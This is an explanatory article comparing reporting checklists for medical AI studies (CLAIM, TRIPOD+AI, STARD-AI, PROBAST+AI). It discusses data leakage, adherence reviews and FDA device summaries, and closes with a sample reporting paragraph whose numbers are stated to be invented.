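*Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)* (Tejani, Klontzas and Gatti, 2024) has 44 items for imaging studies, and authors answer each with yes, no or not applicable. *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) covers language models in healthcare. Gallifant and colleagues plan to revise it as the field changes.

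Three of these guidelines can apply to the invented pneumonia detector. CLAIM applies because the model reads images. STARD-AI also applies if the team reports how many pneumonia cases the detector flags, and TRIPOD+AI applies if the detector gives doctors a probability. *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Dentomaxillofacial Radiology*, a practical guide from September 2026, warns that the guidelines serve different purposes and are not interchangeable. For studies that span several hospitals, Collins and colleagues also refer authors to TRIPOD-Cluster, a checklist for reporting how performance varies between hospitals.

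*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) gives people judging a study 16 questions about how a team developed a model and 18 about how it tested the model. The questions cover four domains: participants and data sources, predictors, outcome, and analysis. In the testing part, reviewers assess the risk of bias, meaning the potential for systematic error in the measured performance. According to *Explainable and Interpretable AI for Voice and Speech Analysis in Clinical Care* (2026), the analysis domain includes data leakage, and the predictors domain includes whether an input will be available when doctors use the model. A reviewer could therefore mark down a model that predicts death from billing codes, because the codes may not be available then.

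Collins and colleagues state that TRIPOD+AI is not a tool for appraising quality. A paper can follow it completely and still describe a badly designed study.

### The checklists compared

The table compares the three checklists that apply to the pneumonia detector. Words in quotation marks come from the guidelines.

| Matter | TRIPOD+AI | STARD-AI | CLAIM, 2024 update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the data | "Describe the sources of data separately for the development and evaluation datasets" | The source, and whether the data came from routine care, a collection made for the study or an open repository | "State the source(s) of data", with links if available |
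| Level of the split | "whether the data were partitioned"; no item on the level | How the team trained and tested the model, with sample sizes; no item on the level | "Level at which partitions are disjoint" |
| Overlap checks | No item, but the glossary specifies "no overlap in participants" | No item | No item |
| External testing | "Identify any differences between the development and evaluation data" | How any independent dataset differs from the data used for training and internal testing | "Testing on external data" |
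| Uncertainty | "Report model performance estimates with confidence intervals" | "Estimates of diagnostic accuracy and their precision" | "Statistical measures of significance and uncertainty" |
| Availability of data and code | "Provide details of the availability of the study data", and the same for the analysis code | "Availability of datasets and code; detailing any restrictions on their reuse and repurposing" | "Statement about the availability of software, trained model, and/or data" |

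CLAIM is the only checklist with an item on the level at which data are split, such as by patient or by image, and Tejani and colleagues want authors to state the level in the abstract as well. But a study that splits by image satisfies the item by reporting that it did. No checklist has an item on searching for shared patients or copied images.

The guidelines also differ on what "external" means. Tejani and colleagues describe a completely external dataset, such as one from another institution. Moons and colleagues define external validation as testing on participants whose data the team did not use for development, which could include later patients at the same hospital. Authors can avoid the ambiguity by stating which hospital the test data came from and the dates they cover.

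In CLAIM, Tejani and colleagues recommend that researchers who use open data keep the established split, so that readers can compare the result with earlier papers. But a team that followed this advice with the second version of Kermany's retinal dataset would have repeated the leak in the supplied split. It is better to report two scores, one on the established split for comparison with earlier papers and one on a patient-level split to support any claim about new patients.

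### Complying without letting anyone check

The hospital team can satisfy the availability items in all three checklists by writing that patient confidentiality prevents it from sharing its X-rays or code, since the checklists require authors to describe access, not to grant it. The team can meet most of the other items in the same way, by naming its hospital, stating that it split the data by patient and giving a confidence interval for its 0.91. The paper would read the same even if a programming error had put 300 patients into both the training and test sets.

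Two items come closer to letting outsiders check a result. Under TRIPOD+AI, authors should describe the trained model in enough detail for others to test it on new patients. Another hospital could then run the model on its own X-rays even though the training data are private. However, Collins and colleagues list "proprietary" among the restrictions authors may declare. Under STARD-AI, authors state whether the model's outputs are "stored, auditable and available for evaluation, if necessary". If the hospital has kept each patient's score and label, an auditor could recalculate the AUROC without seeing an X-ray, but authors can also report that they stored no outputs.

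Another STARD-AI item calls for publishing the counts behind a paper's percentages, which lets readers check the arithmetic. From 80 pneumonias found, 20 missed, 90 false alarms and 810 correct negatives, for example, a reader can recalculate the sensitivity and specificity and estimate what share of alerts would be correct where pneumonia is rarer. These checks can expose an inconsistency, but they can't show that the counts are right.

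Authors have some incentive to share more than the checklists require. Wu and colleagues found that papers with both public data and shared code received 110% more citations on average than papers with neither. Part of this difference may be due to which groups share their work and where they publish, rather than to sharing itself.

### How well authors follow the guidelines

Reviewers usually measure adherence by counting the items that a paper reports. *Adherence to TRIPOD+AI guideline* (de Kanter, Kaul and colleagues) provides an updated tool for doing this. Most of the recent item-by-item evidence cited here comes from two reviews of dental imaging that used CLAIM.

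*Deep Learning for the Assessment of Alveolar Bone Loss on Intraoral Radiographs* (Hashim, Gismalla and colleagues, 2026) examined 16 publications about models that detect or measure bone loss around the teeth. Only four confirmed that no patient appeared in more than one part of the data. The others split the data by image or did not report whether they split by image or by patient. A full set of these X-rays has 14 to 20 images per patient, so splitting by image would almost always put images from the same patient in both the training and test sets.

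Of the 16 publications, 14 reported no external test, 13 did not share code and 15 did not share data. None explained its sample size, described how it handled missing data, gave a registration number or said where to find a study protocol.

Despite these gaps, the publications reported between 67% and 82% of the applicable CLAIM items, with a median of 77%. The scores are high because every item counts equally. Hashim and colleagues used the 2020 version, which has 42 items. A paper that omits only the level at which it split its data and its external test would score 40 out of 42, or 95%, the same as a paper that omits only its funding and its protocol. Tejani and colleagues point out that CLAIM was not designed as a scoring system, although reviewers use it as one.

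Hashim and colleagues also judged the risk of bias separately. They rated a study as high risk if its test patients were not independent of its training patients, whatever else it reported. They found that most of the publications had a high or unclear risk of bias, which is more useful to know than the 77%.

*Artificial Intelligence for Radiographic Diagnosis of Peri-Implantitis* (2026) reviews studies of models that detect inflammation around dental implants. The studies reported between 27 and 33 of the 40 CLAIM items (67.5% to 82.5%), with a mean score of 73.3%. No study, including the highest-scoring one, tested its model on external data. None described the patients in each part of the data split either, so readers couldn't tell whether the test patients were easier cases.

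Both reviews are about dentistry, and other specialties may do better. But Reinke and colleagues found poor documentation in imaging challenges, which suggests that the problem is wider.

Checklists can also be published with gaps. One team attached a copy of *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist* to a preprint but gave no page reference for nine of its 48 entries, including sample size and the availability of data and code. The paper may still contain some of this information, but an editor could have noticed the blanks quickly.

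Poor reporting also limits PROBAST+AI. *Machine Learning Prediction Models for Preeclampsia*, a 2026 review, used the older version of the tool. Many of the studies it covered did not report their safeguards against leakage, so according to the review, PROBAST+AI would probably have measured missing information more than actual bias.

### What a checklist can't catch

Wu and colleagues note that users can enter faulty information in a checklist and that checklists don't directly help anyone validate a method. Someone still has to audit the work, which is getting harder because the number of health AI papers more than doubled between 2018 and 2021.

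Most faulty entries are probably honest mistakes. A team that uses two overlapping brain tumour collections may report an external test in good faith, and a team that reuses faulty data preparation code can describe every step correctly.

A checklist works better when the authors already have the information that would expose the error. For example, TRIPOD+AI has an item on how and when researchers measured each input. An author who writes that coders assigned the diagnosis codes after discharge reveals the leak. If the author writes only "diagnosis codes from the same admission", the reader has to know how hospitals bill to notice it.

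### Four checks to report beside the checklist

*Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* recommends several checks that take little effort and argues that CLAIM and TRIPOD+AI already have items where they could be reported. For example, the result of a duplicate search could go under TRIPOD+AI's item on data preparation, which includes quality checking. The table includes that paper's duplicate search and baseline without anatomy, and adds overlap counts and shuffled labels.

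| Check | What to report | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate search | The number of test images with a near-copy in training, the similarity measure, and the counts at several thresholds | Different images of the same patient |
| Patient and site overlap | The number of test patients, and of test hospitals, that also appear in training | Overlap in data without identifiers, or in pretraining data that the developer hasn't disclosed |
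| Baseline that sees no anatomy | Its score on the same test set, next to the main model's | Clues in the pixels that leave no trace in the file properties |
| Shuffled labels | The test AUROC after retraining, with its confidence interval | Inputs that contain the answer |

The paper gives the header baseline the most weight, because deleting near-copies from the brain tumour collection did not expose its main problem.

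A duplicate search that finds nothing may be broken. When the same researchers matched images to the original release to recover patient identifiers, they found that the files stored each image with its rows and columns swapped. Without correcting for this, the search would have matched nothing and given no error message. A team can guard against this by adding resized copies of some training images to the test set and checking that the search finds them. It should also run the search on a collection known to have no duplicates, because the perceptual hash in the audit failed that test.

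For public data, the paper also recommends publishing the list of files in each part of the split, so that anyone can rebuild it and repeat the checks. A hospital with private data usually can't do this, but it can publish all four results without identifying a patient. Outsiders still have to trust the numbers, but a specific claim such as "0 of 1,000 test patients appear in training" is harder to make carelessly than a tick beside "patient-level split".

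### What the public can learn about cleared devices

Most medical AI products in the United States need authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the FDA had authorised 1,357 AI devices by December 2025, 258 of them that year. Radiology accounts for 1,039 of the total. Nearly all devices enter the market through the 510(k) pathway, in which a company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, usually without running a new clinical trial.

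For most of these devices, the FDA posts a summary written by the manufacturer. It describes the product's intended use, the older device it is compared with, and the performance testing. Some summaries include the number of patients and hospitals, the scanner makers, how radiologists set the labels, and sensitivity with a confidence interval. Others contain little more than a statement that the device met its performance goals.

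The summaries don't include the test images or each patient's result, so an outsider can't rerun the test or check whether any patients were also in the training data. They also rarely allow a fair comparison between products because each company tests on its own patients, the same problem a reader has when comparing the two pneumonia teams. Wu and colleagues describe the FDA's process as heavily emphasizing validation and reproducibility, but companies share much of the evidence only with the regulator.

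Stanford HAI also reports that only 2.4% of the devices with clinical studies had data from randomised trials, so there is very little trial evidence on whether using these devices helps patients. The other devices may still have good test data, because a study of diagnostic accuracy doesn't need randomisation.

About 10% of clearances in 2025 included a plan that lets the company make specified updates after authorisation. Published results for these products may therefore describe an older version than the one on sale, so a hospital should ask the vendor which version produced them. Two modules of Comp2Comp, a package for analysing CT scans, also received clearance in 2025. The package's code is open, so a hospital can test it on its own patients before deciding whether to use it.

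### A model reporting paragraph

The following passage shows how the two pneumonia teams could report a joint study on one public benchmark and two private hospitals. All the numbers are invented. A full paper would also include a table reporting the patients' ages, severity of illness and missing data.

> We trained methods A and B on a public benchmark (version 2.1) of 30,000 chest X-rays from 12,000 adults at one US hospital. Its supplied split puts 212 patients in both training and test, so we made a new patient-level split, with 9,600 patients for training, 1,200 for validation and 1,200 for testing, and one X-ray per test patient. We then tested both models, with unchanged thresholds, on consecutive adults who had a chest X-ray in the emergency department of Hospital 1 (1,000 patients) or Hospital 2 (1,200 patients) between January and June 2026. Two radiologists labelled each hospital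 X-ray without seeing the models' output, and a third settled disagreements. Software extracted the public labels from written reports. No patient appears in more than one part of the public data, and neither private hospital contributed training data. Fourteen patients had X-rays at both hospitals, and we kept them only in Hospital 1's test set. A search for near-copies (correlation of at least 0.98) found none between the training images and any test set, and it found all 50 copies we had planted as a control. On the public test set, a model that read only file size and image dimensions had an AUROC of 0.58 (95% interval 0.53 to 0.63), and method B trained on shuffled labels had an AUROC of 0.51 (0.46 to 0.56). Method B's AUROC with the correct labels was 0.90 (0.87 to 0.93) on the public test set, 0.85 (0.80 to 0.90) at Hospital 1 and 0.82 (0.77 to 0.87) at Hospital 2. In the same order,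 B's AUROC minus A's, from a paired bootstrap, was 0.015 (0.001 to 0.029), 0.004 (−0.020 to 0.028) and −0.006 (−0.027 to 0.015). B found 153 of 180 pneumonias on the public test set, 56 of 80 at Hospital 1 and 78 of 120 at Hospital 2, and it raised false alarms for 102 of 1,020, 110 of 920 and 108 of 1,080 patients without pneumonia. Our code, the trained models and the list of files in each part of the public data are in an open repository. The hospitals can't release their X-rays, but both have stored every label and model output for audit, and Hospital 2 will run other teams' models on the same 1,200 patients until December 2028.

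The passage supports the claim that B ranks patients slightly better than A on this benchmark, but not at the two hospitals, where the intervals for B's lead include zero. Readers can calculate from the counts that B's sensitivity fell from 0.85 on the benchmark to 0.70 and 0.65 at the hospitals, and that only 56 of its 166 alerts at Hospital 1 were correct.

Outsiders can rerun the entire public part of the study, including the four checks. They can't verify the 14 shared patients or the radiologists' labels. But the developers of a third method can send it to Hospital 2 to be compared with A and B on the same patients.
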